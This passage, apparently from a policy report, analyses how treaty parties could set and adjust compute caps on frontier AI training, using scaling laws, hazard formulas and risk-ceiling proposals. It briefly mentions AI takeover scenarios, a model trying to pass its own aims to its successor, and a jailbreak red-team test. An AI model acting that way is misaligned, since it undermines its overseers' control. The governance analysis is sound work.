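A safe cap requires a lower bound on $F(D,0)$, an amount of compute that is certainly not enough to reach the danger threshold. Most forecasting methods estimate an amount that would be enough, which is much less useful here.

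Companies usually predict a large model's performance with scaling laws, formulas fitted to small training runs that relate compute to the loss, or prediction error. MIRI sees two obstacles to using them to set a cap. The loss doesn't directly measure real abilities, such as doing research, so someone has to work out how the two are related. The formulas also assume that methods and data stay the same, but both change. If the halt stopped methods and data from improving, MIRI thinks the predictions could become reliable, so the research restrictions might eventually give the parties a better estimate of where the danger begins.

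In 2023, Epoch AI tried to connect the loss to an ability with a method called the Direct Approach, which it used to estimate the compute needed for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The idea is that the better a model predicts human writing, the more of its output a judge has to read before telling it apart from a human expert's. If a judge would have to read something as long as a scientific paper, the model can probably do scientific work. The required length is roughly inversely proportional to how far the loss lies above its lowest possible value, and a scaling law published in 2022 gives the compute needed to reach a given loss.

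Two of the inputs came from a poll of Epoch's staff: the length of text, with an 80% interval from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, and how much more text a human judge needs than a perfect one, with a median answer of 53 times. The compute estimate is very sensitive to both guesses. With Epoch's central values, the required compute rises with about the 6.5th power of the length, so going from the bottom of the interval to the top multiplies it by about 20 trillion (own arithmetic).

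Epoch described the Direct Approach's result as a soft upper bound, because somebody might find a way to automate good reasoning that takes less compute than imitating human text. It therefore shrank its estimates towards $10^{25}$ FLOP, the size of the largest run at the time, so that an estimate of $10^{32}$ would become $10^{30}$ (own arithmetic). It also counted compute in terms of 2023 methods, and three years of progress would divide the figure by a further 27 if $a$ is 3, or by 1,000 if $a$ is 10. A treaty body that set its cap just under an upper bound could easily set it above the true requirement.

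The remaining method uses benchmark scores. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, capability rises by $k$ units for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. If $D$ lies $\Delta C$ units above the frontier, then

$$\frac{F(D,0)}{F_{\text{frontier}}} = e^{\Delta C / k}.$$

The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With the average $k$ of 0.168, reaching a danger threshold one year ahead of the frontier takes 26 times the compute. The Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 values of $k$ give 16 and 98 times, respectively. The 100-fold distance in the first example equals about 17 months of progress at the recent pace. If training runs stopped growing, covering that distance would take about 31 months, using the study's efficiency factor of about 6 a year (own arithmetic).

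That calculation requires a score for $D$, and nobody has one. The study extrapolates the frontier to a score of about 4.4 by October 2028, but we cannot tell from its scale whether a model with that score could run a research project alone. The study also warns that the trend could speed up if AI helps with research, or slow if developers stop increasing compute, as they would have to under a cap.

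Such regressions rest on little data. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) collected records for 62 AI systems up to August 12, 2026, and only seven had both a training-compute estimate and a METR time horizon. Compute figures were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including all those released in 2026. The measured time horizon also depends on the version of METR's test. For the same models, a tenfold difference in time horizon on the old task suite corresponds to about a 16-fold difference on the new one (own arithmetic from the paper's fitted slope). A treaty that set $D$ at a one-month horizon would therefore have to name the version of the test.

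Training compute also determines only part of what a model can do. Letting a model work longer on each problem can raise its performance, so a model that is below $D$ after training might reach it if given enough compute at run time. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes a rough correction, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and the compute used to run the model. A treaty that uses $F(D,0)$ would then need to state a compute budget for running the model. Barnett thinks that if dangerous results need very large budgets, they may be possible only on big clusters that inspectors already watch.

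The best available evidence may come from models that have crossed a danger threshold. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, High but not Critical in cybersecurity. If the company told inspectors how much compute each model took, Astra's figure would be an upper bound on the compute needed to reach the Critical level, and Sol's would be a rough lower bound. The lower bound holds only if Sol was trained with the best methods of its day and the testers drew out everything it could do. If Astra crossed the threshold because of better training methods and not more compute, it might even have used less compute than Sol, and the parties would have to set the cap below Astra's figure.

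## How would a cap that holds risk constant behave?

A freeze and a danger margin both fix a level of capability, but the risk at that level keeps changing. A small monthly chance of catastrophe adds up, so a world that keeps the same AI for ten years takes that chance 120 times. Software progress raises the risk by letting more people train a model of the permitted level, and a growing stock of chips raises it by letting them run more copies. Meanwhile, the risk falls as safety researchers learn to control such models, software companies repair the flaws the models find, and governments prepare for attacks. There is no reason to expect these changes to cancel out.

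Parties who want constant risk therefore raise the permitted level when defences improve faster than the danger grows, and lower it when they don't.

### The formula

Let $\lambda$ be the hazard, the chance of catastrophe per month. Suppose that it depends on $E$, the effective compute of the largest permitted run, and on the state of the defences $t$ years after the agreement began:

$$\lambda(E,t) = \lambda_0 \left(\frac{E}{E_0}\right)^{\beta} d^{-t}.$$

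$\lambda_0$ and $E_0$ are the hazard and the effective compute on the first day. $\beta$ measures how steeply the hazard rises with effective compute. $d$ is the factor by which better defences divide the hazard each year, after allowing for whatever makes the same model more dangerous, such as wider access to it.

Keeping $\lambda$ at $\lambda_0$ means letting effective compute grow by a factor of $d^{1/\beta}$ a year. Software progress supplies a factor of $a$ without any change in the size of the run, so the cap in ordinary FLOP is

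$$T(t) = T(0)\left(\frac{d^{1/\beta}}{a}\right)^{t}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each tenfold rise in effective compute triples the hazard and that defences halve it every year. Then $\beta$ is $\log_{10} 3$, or about 0.48, and $d$ is 2. The permitted effective compute grows by a factor of $2^{1/0.48}$, or about 4.3, each year. If $a$ is 10, software progress is faster than this growth, so the cap must fall 2.3-fold a year. If $a$ is 3, it is slower, and the cap can rise 1.4-fold a year.

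Over five years, a cap that starts at $10^{24}$ FLOP would fall to $1.4 \times 10^{22}$ in the first case and rise to $5.9 \times 10^{24}$ in the second. A freeze on capability would lower it to $10^{19}$ in the first case and $4 \times 10^{21}$ in the second. The table shows how the yearly change in the cap depends on the other two inputs. All figures are my own calculations.

| Effect of a tenfold rise in effective compute on the hazard | Yearly change in the hazard of a fixed capability | Yearly change in permitted effective compute | Cap if $a = 3$ | Cap if $a = 10$ |
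|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles it | Halves | Grows 10× | Rises 3.3× | Stays the same |
| Triples it | Halves | Grows 4.3× | Rises 1.4× | Falls 2.3× |
| Triples it | Falls by a third | Grows 2.3× | Falls 1.3× | Falls 4.3× |
| Triples it | None | None | Falls 3× | Falls 10× |
| Triples it | Rises by half | Shrinks 2.3× | Falls 7× | Falls 23× |

A cap that holds risk constant is often looser than one that holds capability constant, but it doesn't have to be. If the hazard of a fixed capability doesn't change, the two caps are the same. If the hazard rises by half each year, perhaps because the number of people with access triples while defences only halve the danger, the cap that holds risk constant must fall faster.

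Published estimates of $a$ lie on both sides of 4.3, so delegations that fully agreed about the danger and the defences could still disagree about whether to raise or lower the cap.

The formula also assumes that the parties accept the hazard they start with. To halve it, they would have to cut the cap in the first example 4.3-fold on the first day.

### The danger of having a model and the danger of training the next one

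The formula treats all danger as a matter of how capable the best model is. Gan, an economist, uses a richer model in his 2026 papers, in which the hazard is

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot{F}\right]e^{-S}.$$

Here $F$ is capability, not the required compute. It runs from 0, when AI can fully automate software engineering, to 1, when AI outperforms the best human experts at nearly everything. State hazard, $h(F)$, is the monthly danger of having a model with capability $F$ in use. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It equals $k(F)$, the danger per unit of capability gained, times the pace of progress, $\dot{F}$. $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves both hazards.

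Slowing down does not by itself reduce step hazard, because developers still have to make the same capability gains, and it adds months of state hazard. It therefore reduces overall risk only if people learn something useful in the meantime. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a rule that cuts capability research to 7.7% of a laboratory's compute, so that capability takes 30 months instead of 18 to rise from 0 to 1. If safety research produces nothing, the slowdown raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

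A pause can also come too late. In the same scenario at full speed, from about month 16 onwards, pausing for a month adds more danger than the usual amount of safety research removes. By then the model in use is already very dangerous, and little of the increase in capability remains to be made safer by new knowledge.

To hold the hazard at a ceiling $\bar{c}$, a regulator can solve the equation for the pace:

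$$\dot{F} = \frac{\bar{c}\,e^{S} - h(F)}{k(F)}.$$

The danger of the model already in use, its state hazard, counts against the risk allowance first, and developers can use only the remainder to train a stronger model. As safety knowledge accumulates, the allowance grows and they can move faster. But if the state hazard alone exceeds the ceiling, even a complete stop in training would not comply. The parties would then have to restrict the current model's use, as they would with a model that had already crossed a danger threshold, but in this case until safety research caught up.

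Gan bases the model's numbers on the judgments of the AI Futures Project. At full speed, the climb takes 18 months, with a 75% probability that humans irreversibly lose control. He assumes that risk is concentrated at higher capability levels, which puts three quarters of the hazard in the last three months. The monthly hazard starts below 0.5%. His ceiling is 4.92% a month for all companies together, and laboratories at full speed would not reach it until month 13. A constant-risk rule would barely constrain them for a year and then restrain them severely, just when competitive pressure was probably strongest.

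### How much safety research a ceiling requires

Without any safety knowledge, the final model in this scenario would have a state hazard 57 times the ceiling. Bringing the hazard below the ceiling takes 5.8 halvings. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if a laboratory devotes all its compute to safety research, so the full reduction takes at least 17.2 months.

These times depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan chose a value that makes a one-year pause at the start cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. With that value, the ceiling delays development by 12 months. The delay is 25 months if research is half as productive and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Parties who promise a fixed level of risk therefore can't also promise a date by which stronger AI will be legal. A rule that fixes shares of compute sets the dates but leaves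 the risk uncertain.

Gan finds a way to keep both promises if safety research is productive enough. A laboratory devotes a year to safety, and then does the development it would have done at full speed. His scenario assumes that the laboratory's compute quadruples during that year, so this development needs only an eighth of its compute instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. This works if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as he assumed. At that minimum, the probability of catastrophe falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. The permitted level would stay flat for a year and then rise as quickly as it would have without any rule. This plan depends on knowledge from weak models carrying over to strong ones. If half of that knowledge goes out of date, research has to be more productive than he assumed.

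### Rivals and a growing stock of chips

The growth in compute that makes Gan's plan work also makes a pause less stable. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Both stop improving their AI, but their compute keeps doubling every six months. If the follower cheated on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. After two years of pause, it would need only 5.7 months, although the visible gap between the two countries had not changed. The leader would have less than half as long to discover the breach and respond.

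The 12 months come from an AI Futures Project estimate, and Gan calls the calibration illustrative. The direction of the result is more robust than the date, because a secret programme that starts later has more chips. A cap that holds capability constant could therefore let the risk of the agreement collapsing grow. The hazard equation omits this risk, so a body that adjusted the cap by that equation alone would miss it.

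A country that adopts a risk ceiling alone may increase the danger for everyone. In Gan's simulation, a monthly ceiling lowers the probability that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65% when there is no rival. When a follower keeps racing, the ceiling raises the global probability of catastrophe from 80% to 97%. The leader slows down late, when AI is already very capable, and the follower nearly catches up. The follower's contribution to the global probability rises from 13 to 47 percentage points.

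The result depends on the assumption that the danger from both countries ends once either one completes the climb. If the follower's danger continues until it finishes too, the global probability is 99% with or without the ceiling. Under the first assumption, a rule that keeps capability research at 5% of compute and safety research at 25% throughout does better, bringing the global probability down to 41%. Gan's result is therefore an argument against a unilateral ceiling, but not against restraint in general.

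### The proposal for 1% a month

The most concrete proposal to regulate AI by its risk is nevertheless domestic. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project published four options for pacing AI development within the United States. About a week earlier, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for such pacing. The AI Futures Project called its options tentative and said it had spent "the better part of a week" on them.

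The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. A second sets minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research that the companies must publish. A third lets companies use only older models, perhaps those trained at least nine months earlier, to help with AI research. The group considers the fourth, a limit on risk itself, ideal, though it would take the longest to prepare.

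Under the fourth option, the government would appoint several outside organisations as risk assessors and give them the same access to a company's systems as its employees have. Each assessor would estimate the risk from that company's operations over a coming period. The company's official risk would be a weighted average of these estimates, with the same weights used for every company. The government would require this average to stay below a ceiling, for example a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month.

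The AI Futures Project prefers a risk ceiling to limits on compute because a ceiling rewards whatever makes AI safer. If a company catches its model trying to pass its own aims on to its successor, slowing down helps a little, but the company should withdraw the model. A risk ceiling gives it a reason to do so, and to use safer designs even when they are less efficient. The group also argues that a fixed limit on research compute adds most of its extra time at low levels of capability, whereas the group, as in *AI 2040*, wants that time at high levels.

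### Where the 1% comes from

The group started with Gan's illustrative judgments, an 18-month climb at full speed with a 75% chance of irreversible takeover by AI. It supposed that good regulation could reduce that chance to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. It then divided the remaining risk among three companies and the months of the climb, and got roughly 1% per company per month.

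A 40% probability corresponds to a total hazard of 0.51. Spread over 18 months and three companies, that is 0.95% a month for each company. If regulation stretched the climb to 30 months, each company's monthly hazard would be 0.57% (own arithmetic). The group notes that the early stages may be less dangerous than the later ones, in which case the monthly maximum would have to exceed the average.

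The ceiling of 1% a month is what the group thinks one country could achieve without losing its lead, not a risk the group considers acceptable. The group makes this point by comparing the ceiling to aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A 1% monthly risk is about 14 in a million per hour, or roughly 14,000 times the aviation limit (own arithmetic), for an outcome far worse than a plane crash. The group thinks even this ceiling would be extremely difficult to achieve, because companies would need plans for events such as a training run that produces a far more capable model than expected.

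An international agreement could aim for a risk below 1%. The AI Futures Project thinks domestic restraint can gain about a year at most, whereas an agreement could gain years or decades. Treaty parties that copied the 1% would be using a figure the group derived from the fear of being overtaken.

### A monthly ceiling or a total budget

A risk of 1% a month compounds to 11% over one year and 45% over five. If three companies are at the cap and each independently poses that risk, the total is 30% over one year and 84% over five (own arithmetic).

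Freezing capability and holding risk constant lead to very different total probabilities of catastrophe. Suppose the hazard starts at 1% a month and, with capability frozen, defences halve it every year, as in the invented example. Under a freeze, this probability would be 15% after five years and would never exceed 16% (own arithmetic). Under constant risk, it would be 45% after five years and would approach certainty if the agreement lasted long enough. A constant-risk cap allows more capable AI whenever safety improves, so the monthly risk never falls.

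Some people would accept a constant level of risk for a few years, because stronger AI could cure diseases or speed up safety research, but it is hard to see why anyone would accept it indefinitely. So a risk target needs an end date or a ceiling that falls over time.

The parties can address the problem directly by setting a total risk budget for the whole agreement and dividing it up. A budget of 10% would last ten and a half months at 1% a month, or ten years at 0.09% a month (own arithmetic). Gan points out that a monthly ceiling guarantees little by itself. His ceiling of 4.92% a month for 30 months would permit a total risk of up to 77%, slightly more than the 75% he starts with at full speed. The simulated risk is much lower because laboratories stay well below the ceiling most of the time.

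Under a risk budget, the parties would have to reserve some of the budget for the years after training stops, or restrict existing models as well. Models in use still carry state hazard, so stopping training once they have used up the budget would not keep the parties within it.

### Who estimates the risk?

Everything so far assumes that somebody can measure the hazard. Assessors cannot estimate it by counting catastrophes when none have happened, and a year without one would be weak evidence that the risk is low. A company running a 5% monthly risk of catastrophe would still have a 54% chance of getting through a year without one (own arithmetic).

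Loss of control is hard to define because, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges, it could happen gradually. If the threshold is a billion deaths, governments may have lost the power to act long before it is reached. An earlier threshold, such as the point at which a company's chief executive can no longer switch off its data centre, is more useful but vaguer and harder to agree on.

Experts also disagree by large factors. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%, compared with the AI Futures Project's 75%, though the surveys did not ask quite the same question. In the invented example, a tenfold disagreement about the hazard becomes a 125-fold disagreement about the cap (own arithmetic). Averaging several assessors' estimates doesn't remove the problem, because the result depends on the method of averaging. If one assessor estimates 0.1% a month and another 10%, the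 ordinary average is about 5% and the geometric average is 1%. The corresponding caps differ about 30-fold.

The AI Futures Project raises several objections to its own proposal. The assessors have to be competent, and the government has to take their judgment seriously. Companies would press the assessors to find their AI safe, and it is difficult to build an institution that can resist this. A ceiling on near-term risk also gives companies little reason to fund long-term safety research or to worry about a rival stealing their model. If the scheme worked badly, it could displace simpler rules that are harder to cheat.

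The group is also concerned about political abuse. A compute limit applies to every company equally, so an official who wanted to favour one would have to ignore its violations, which outsiders could discover. But if the decision rests on an assessor's opinion, a government could punish a company it disliked, and nobody could prove that the opinion was biased.

The group replies that it would begin with the pause or the compute shares, which are easier to verify, and introduce risk ceilings later if the institutions proved good enough. It also suggests that the government and the companies test these arrangements beforehand. This reply is weaker for a treaty, because Washington and Beijing would have to agree on the assessors, which the group concedes is harder than choosing them at home. But there would also be more time to work out the details.

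A treaty could keep the risk assessment separate from the cap's daily operation. Inspectors would enforce a FLOP limit, as under the other targets, and the parties would use the assessors' estimates only when reviewing that limit. A biased estimate could still distort the cap, but it couldn't single out one company.

### When may the cap rise?

Constant risk is the target most likely to require the parties to raise the cap. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how they should make that decision. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed a compute limit like the one in MIRI's draft, and that they raise it in steps as they meet certain conditions. He found no model for this in the treaties he surveyed, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement. They say how a state may leave, but none names criteria for ending the whole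 treaty because it has achieved its purpose.

Finke judges each possible condition by four criteria. He considers accuracy the most important, meaning that the condition should reflect the true level of risk even when companies try to manipulate it. Next is sovereignty, which means leaving states enough freedom that they don't cheat, and then verifiability, which means everyone should be able to see whether the parties have met the condition. The last is precedent, meaning that the condition should ideally have worked in an earlier treaty. His ratings are qualitative judgments.

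| Condition for raising the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| An extraordinary event, as judged by one state | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

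Progress in safety and preparedness comes closest to measuring risk, and it is the only condition Finke rates highly for accuracy. But somebody has to decide how much progress is enough. The parties could ask a council of experts how likely AI is to cause human extinction in the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. Finke expects states to resist being bound by the answer. One government might worry mainly about unemployment and another about rogue AI, and either might be more or less cautious than the council.

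The parties could give the council narrower questions, but it could easily answer them too soon. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful output. None found a method that worked on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people found one within five days. If the parties to a treaty had accepted the first result as proof, they would have raised the cap based on false evidence.

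A record without incidents is easier to check, but someone who wanted the cap to stay low could deliberately cause incidents. More importantly, the safety of weak models is poor evidence that stronger models would be safe.

Finke therefore recommends postponing the decision. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for raising the cap. If the parties couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw after an extraordinary event by giving four months' notice. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long to construct, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement started building one.

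With the invented rates from the start of this section, keeping the cap fixed for five years would leave the hazard 7.6 times higher if $a$ is 10, and less than half its original level if $a$ is 3 (own arithmetic). In the first case, the parties would in effect have relaxed the agreement a great deal before the new organisation proposed anything. The agreement's original text would have to include conditions for lowering the cap, which are at least as urgent as those for raising it.

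### Acting only when a threshold is crossed

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, would put off restrictions until the evidence of danger is clearer. In a 2026 report responding to the same open letter, it proposes an "if-then" version of pacing. The government and the companies would work out in advance which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks, and at what level. If a company crossed one of these thresholds, the government would encourage it to move people and computing power out of that research and into other work, which could be spreading existing AI through the economy or making further automation safer.

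The institute does not think the automation of AI research justifies such measures yet. It wants them planned in advance because it fears a frightened public would otherwise demand crude ones, such as a ban on new data centres. Its main recommendation on the subject is that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, draw up guidelines with input from companies and outside testers. These would cover the thresholds, the human oversight that automated research requires, and how to move resources without ruining the companies.

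People who disagree about the future can agree on this approach now. Someone who doubts that AI will speed up its own development expects never to cross the threshold, so they give up little by accepting it. Someone who expects a sudden acceleration gets a response prepared in advance. One of the institute's five tests for any policy also addresses the fear of political abuse, by requiring that the policy not create a regulator likely to misuse its power.

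Under an if-then rule, risk can rise freely until it reaches the threshold, whereas a constant-risk cap would respond to every change in risk. The if-then rule is therefore less burdensome if the danger never comes, but it depends more heavily on noticing the threshold in time. The institute itself asks how long policymakers would have to decide if progress is exponential, and in Gan's scenario most of the danger arrives within three months.

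The two uses for the freed computing power would reduce risk by different amounts. In Gan's model, a month's pause at the start of the climb removes 0.255 from the total hazard if the research compute goes to safety, but only about 0.057 if all of a laboratory's compute goes to customers (own arithmetic from his formula). The model leaves out anything society might learn from using AI more widely, so it probably undervalues the second use. A regulator trying to hold risk constant would still have to treat an hour of compute spent on safety differently from an hour spent on customers, and the institute's proposal does not yet include a way to do this.

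## How does uncertainty about capability per FLOP change each calculation?

The formulas for the three goals all treat the efficiency factor, $a$, as a known number. A treaty body would have only a range, and a cap calculated from the middle of that range is as likely to be too high as too low. The consequences of an error differ by goal, so this section applies the same range to all three formulas. It uses Anson Ho's best guess from his review for Epoch AI, a tenfold fall in required compute per year with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Ho thinks the evidence looks "pretty shoddy", and the estimates he collected run from 1.1 to 300 when their error bars are included.

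To simplify the arithmetic, let $g = \log_{10} a$, so that $g$ is 1 for a tenfold fall, 0.3 for a twofold fall and 1.7 for a fiftyfold fall. The two ends of Ho's interval are equally far from the middle on this scale, so a bell curve fits it, with median $m = 1$ and standard deviation $s = 0.545$. This makes $a$ lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The distribution gives a 10% chance that $a$ exceeds 50 and a 1% chance that it exceeds about 190 (own arithmetic, like every result below without a named source).

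### A freeze with a stated chance of holding

A cap holds capability at the frozen level only while it stays at or below the compute that level needs. If the parties divide the cap by ten each year, they have an even chance of success at any given date. To improve the odds they have to lower the cap further:

$$\log_{10} T(t) = \log_{10} T(0) - m t - z s t.$$

$z$ is the number of standard deviations that matches the confidence the parties want. It is 0 for an even chance, 1.28 for 90% and 2.33 for 99%. At 90% confidence the cap has to fall fiftyfold a year, because 10% of the distribution lies above the top of an 80% interval. Two delegations that agree on all the evidence could therefore propose caps that differ fivefold after a year, if one accepts an even chance and the other wants 90%.

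How this extra margin grows after the first year depends on the kind of error that Ho's interval describes.

| How the errors behave | Extra margin after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years | 90% cap after 4 years, starting at $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unknown rate persists | 5× | 25× | 625× | $8 \times 10^{19}$ |
| Each year's error is independent | 5× | 10× | 25× | $2 \times 10^{21}$ |
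| Reviewers recalibrate every year | 5× | 5× | 5× | $1 \times 10^{22}$ |

If the true factor is 50 in the first year and stays at 50, the parties make the same fivefold mistake every year, which multiplies to $5^4 = 625$ after four years. If the factor varies from year to year, fast and slow years partly cancel, so the standard deviation grows with the square root of time and the margin after four years is $5^{\sqrt{4}} = 25$. To recalibrate, the reviewers measure how much compute the frozen level needs now and restart the formula from that number. This removes past errors, so the margin has to cover only the year ahead. The cap in the last row assumes that the reviewers found tenfold progress each time.

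Ho's interval is wide mostly because the studies give different estimates of one underlying rate, so the persistent case is probably closest to the truth. That is a problem for a schedule written into a treaty in advance, which after four years would ban runs that a single A100 chip could finish in three days. But a persistent error is the easiest to notice, because after a year of fiftyfold progress reviewers would know they had been using the wrong rate.

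The fivefold margin is a little too optimistic. It has a 90% chance of holding until the next review, so if errors are independent, the chance of going four years without a breach is only 66%. A 90% chance over all four years would require a margin of about 11.5-fold. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers can measure the required compute exactly.

### Two unknowns at the danger threshold

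For a danger threshold, $D$, the parties also don't know where they are starting. Nobody has trained a model that reaches automated research, say, so the compute it would take today is a guess. If the error in that guess is unrelated to the error in the rate, the two combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

$$\log_{10} T(t) = \log_{10} F(D,0) - m t - z\sqrt{s_D^2 + s^2 t^2}.$$

$F(D,0)$ is now a median estimate of the compute needed to reach $D$ at the start, and $s_D$ is the standard deviation of that estimate in powers of ten. The cap $T(t)$, the median rate $m$, its standard deviation $s$ and the confidence level $z$ mean the same as for a freeze. The term $s^2t^2$ comes from assuming that the rate is unknown but constant over time.

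Suppose, with invented numbers, that the median estimate is $10^{28}$ FLOP and $s_D$ is 1. The parties then think there is an 80% chance that the true figure lies between $5 \times 10^{26}$ and $2 \times 10^{29}$.

| Years since the start | Cap with a 50% chance of staying below $D$ | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10^{28}$ | $5 \times 10^{26}$ | $5 \times 10^{25}$ |
| 1 | $10^{27}$ | $3.5 \times 10^{25}$ | $2 \times 10^{24}$ |
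| 2 | $10^{26}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ | $4 \times 10^{22}$ |
| 3 | $10^{25}$ | $3.5 \times 10^{22}$ | $3.5 \times 10^{20}$ |

The 90% column starts at the size of Grok 4's training run and after two years is close to the cap in MIRI's draft. So someone who believes that danger still requires far more compute than today's largest runs use could reasonably sign a cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP if the treaty would take two years to negotiate. The similarity is not evidence for MIRI's number, because the median is invented, and a median of $10^{30}$ would raise every figure in the table a hundredfold.

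At 90% confidence the cap falls 15-fold in the first year, 27-fold in the second and 36-fold in the third. Early on, most of the margin covers uncertainty about $D$, which doesn't grow with time. The error from uncertainty about the rate does grow, and it becomes the larger of the two after 1.8 years. Research that halved $s_D$ before the agreement began would let the parties start with a cap 4.4 times higher, whereas better knowledge of the rate wouldn't change the starting cap. Two years later, halving the uncertainty about the rate would raise the cap slightly more than halving $s_D$.

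A fixed margin hides this change. If a delegation always wants the cap ten times below the median estimate, the chance that the cap is below $D$ falls from 84% on the first day to 75% after two years, even though no one has decided to take more risk.

An $s_D$ of 1 may be too small. The four outright bans that Koopmanschap and Barten list start at $10^{24}$, $10^{25}$, $10^{27}$ and $10^{27}$ FLOP, which have a standard deviation of 1.5 powers of ten. Those limits are policy choices, not estimates of $D$, but people who choose limits that far apart probably don't know $D$ to within a factor of ten.

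Past training runs are also evidence about $D$. If a run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP with today's best methods has not reached the threshold, that rules out the lowest tenth of the invented curve and raises the 90% cap on the first day 2.5-fold, to $1.3 \times 10^{27}$. Grok 4 can't serve as that run, because its methods date from July 2025. At the median rate, its compute was equivalent to only about $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP with October 2026 methods, which excludes less than 1% of the curve. Compute figures for the 2026 models would be more useful, but the developers have not published them.

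### Averaging the hazard

A confidence level doesn't suit a cap meant to hold risk constant, because the target is already a probability. Faster-than-expected software improvement is one more way a catastrophe could happen, and the parties can account for it by averaging the hazard over all the possible rates of improvement.

The average hazard across the possible rates is higher than the hazard at the median rate. In the invented case, the hazard triples with each tenfold rise in effective compute. If the parties set the cap as if $a$ were exactly 10 and it turns out to be 50, effective compute after two years is 25 times what they planned for, and the hazard is 4.6 times the target. If $a$ turns out to be 2, effective compute is 25 times lower than planned, and the hazard is about a fifth of the target. Effective compute is off by a factor of 25 in both cases, but the first error adds 3.6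 times the target hazard while the second removes only 0.8 times. The average of the hazards at rates of 2, 10 and 50 is about twice the target.

Averaging over the whole curve gives almost the same answer:

$$\frac{\text{average } \lambda}{\lambda_0} = \exp\left(\frac{(\beta\, s\, t \ln 10)^2}{2}\right).$$

As before, $\lambda_0$ is the target hazard and $\beta$ is how steeply the hazard rises with effective compute, 0.48 in this example. After two years the average is 2.05 times the target. To bring it back, the parties have to lower the cap 4.5-fold, because the hazard falls more slowly than the compute does. The full formula for a cap that holds the average hazard constant is

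$$\log_{10} T(t) = \log_{10} T(0) + \frac{t \log_{10} d}{\beta} - m t - \frac{\ln 10}{2}\,\beta s^2 t^2,$$

where $d$ is the factor by which better defences divide the hazard each year. The last term is the price of not knowing the rate. It grows with the square of time, so the cap has to be 1.5 times lower after one year, 4.5 times lower after two and about 400 times lower after four.

This rule is less strict than a 90% confidence level for the first four years and stricter after that. The 90% level would require a 25-fold margin after two years. A confidence level depends only on how often the cap fails, while the average also depends on how badly it fails. As the years pass, the worst failures become so bad that they account for most of the average.

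In the two-year calculation, the fastest tenth of the possible rates accounts for 47% of the average hazard. The parties also know least about this part of the curve. Aaron Scher's estimate in MIRI's post is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Its median is only twice Ho's and its lower end is the same, but it would make the constant-risk cap after two years about 19 times lower. With either range, the delegations would mainly be arguing about how likely software is to improve a hundredfold in a year.

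A distribution with a fatter tail than the lognormal could make the calculated average hazard enormous. The formula overstates the problem once the hazard is large, because a monthly probability can't exceed 100%. This is little reassurance when setting the cap, since the agreement will already have failed by the time the hazard is that large.

### Where the assumptions could fail

All three calculations assume that the rate stays the same throughout, even though nobody knows what it is. The most worrying exception is AI that speeds up AI research. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a formal test for this kind of acceleration. It divides the gain in capability between one of a company's frontier models and an earlier one by the time between them:

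$$r_{n,k} = \frac{C_n - C_{n-k}}{t_n - t_{n-k}}.$$

$C_n$ is the capability of the company's $n$th model and $t_n$ is its release date, or ideally the date its training finished. The company crosses the threshold if its capability growth rate, measured from the $k$th model back, is at least five times a reference rate, $r_0$, over at least three months. Using the $k$th model back instead of always the previous one stops a company from escaping the test by releasing models every few weeks.

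If the parties recalibrate the cap once a year, the test would come late. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, a fivefold acceleration raises progress from tenfold a year to 100,000-fold. In the last few months before a review, ordinary progress would already have used most of the headroom, and this acceleration would use the rest in about two months. The three-month minimum would then be a month too long. A shorter window would cause more false alarms from ordinary releases that happened to be good, so a treaty body might prefer an alarm that triggers a quick check instead of an automatic cut.

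The formulas also apply one rate to every size of run. Experiments on small models showed that many past gains were larger in larger runs, so the relevant rate may drop as the cap does. From those experiments, Ho quotes a rate of only 2.23-fold a year for runs of about $10^{23}$ FLOP, near the bottom of his own interval. If that is right, a 90% cap based on the tenfold median would soon be far lower than it needs to be. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* could not check whether the rate depends on run size, because it lacked starting models whose training compute spanned several orders of magnitude. Ho also notes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if progress mostly comes from scale.

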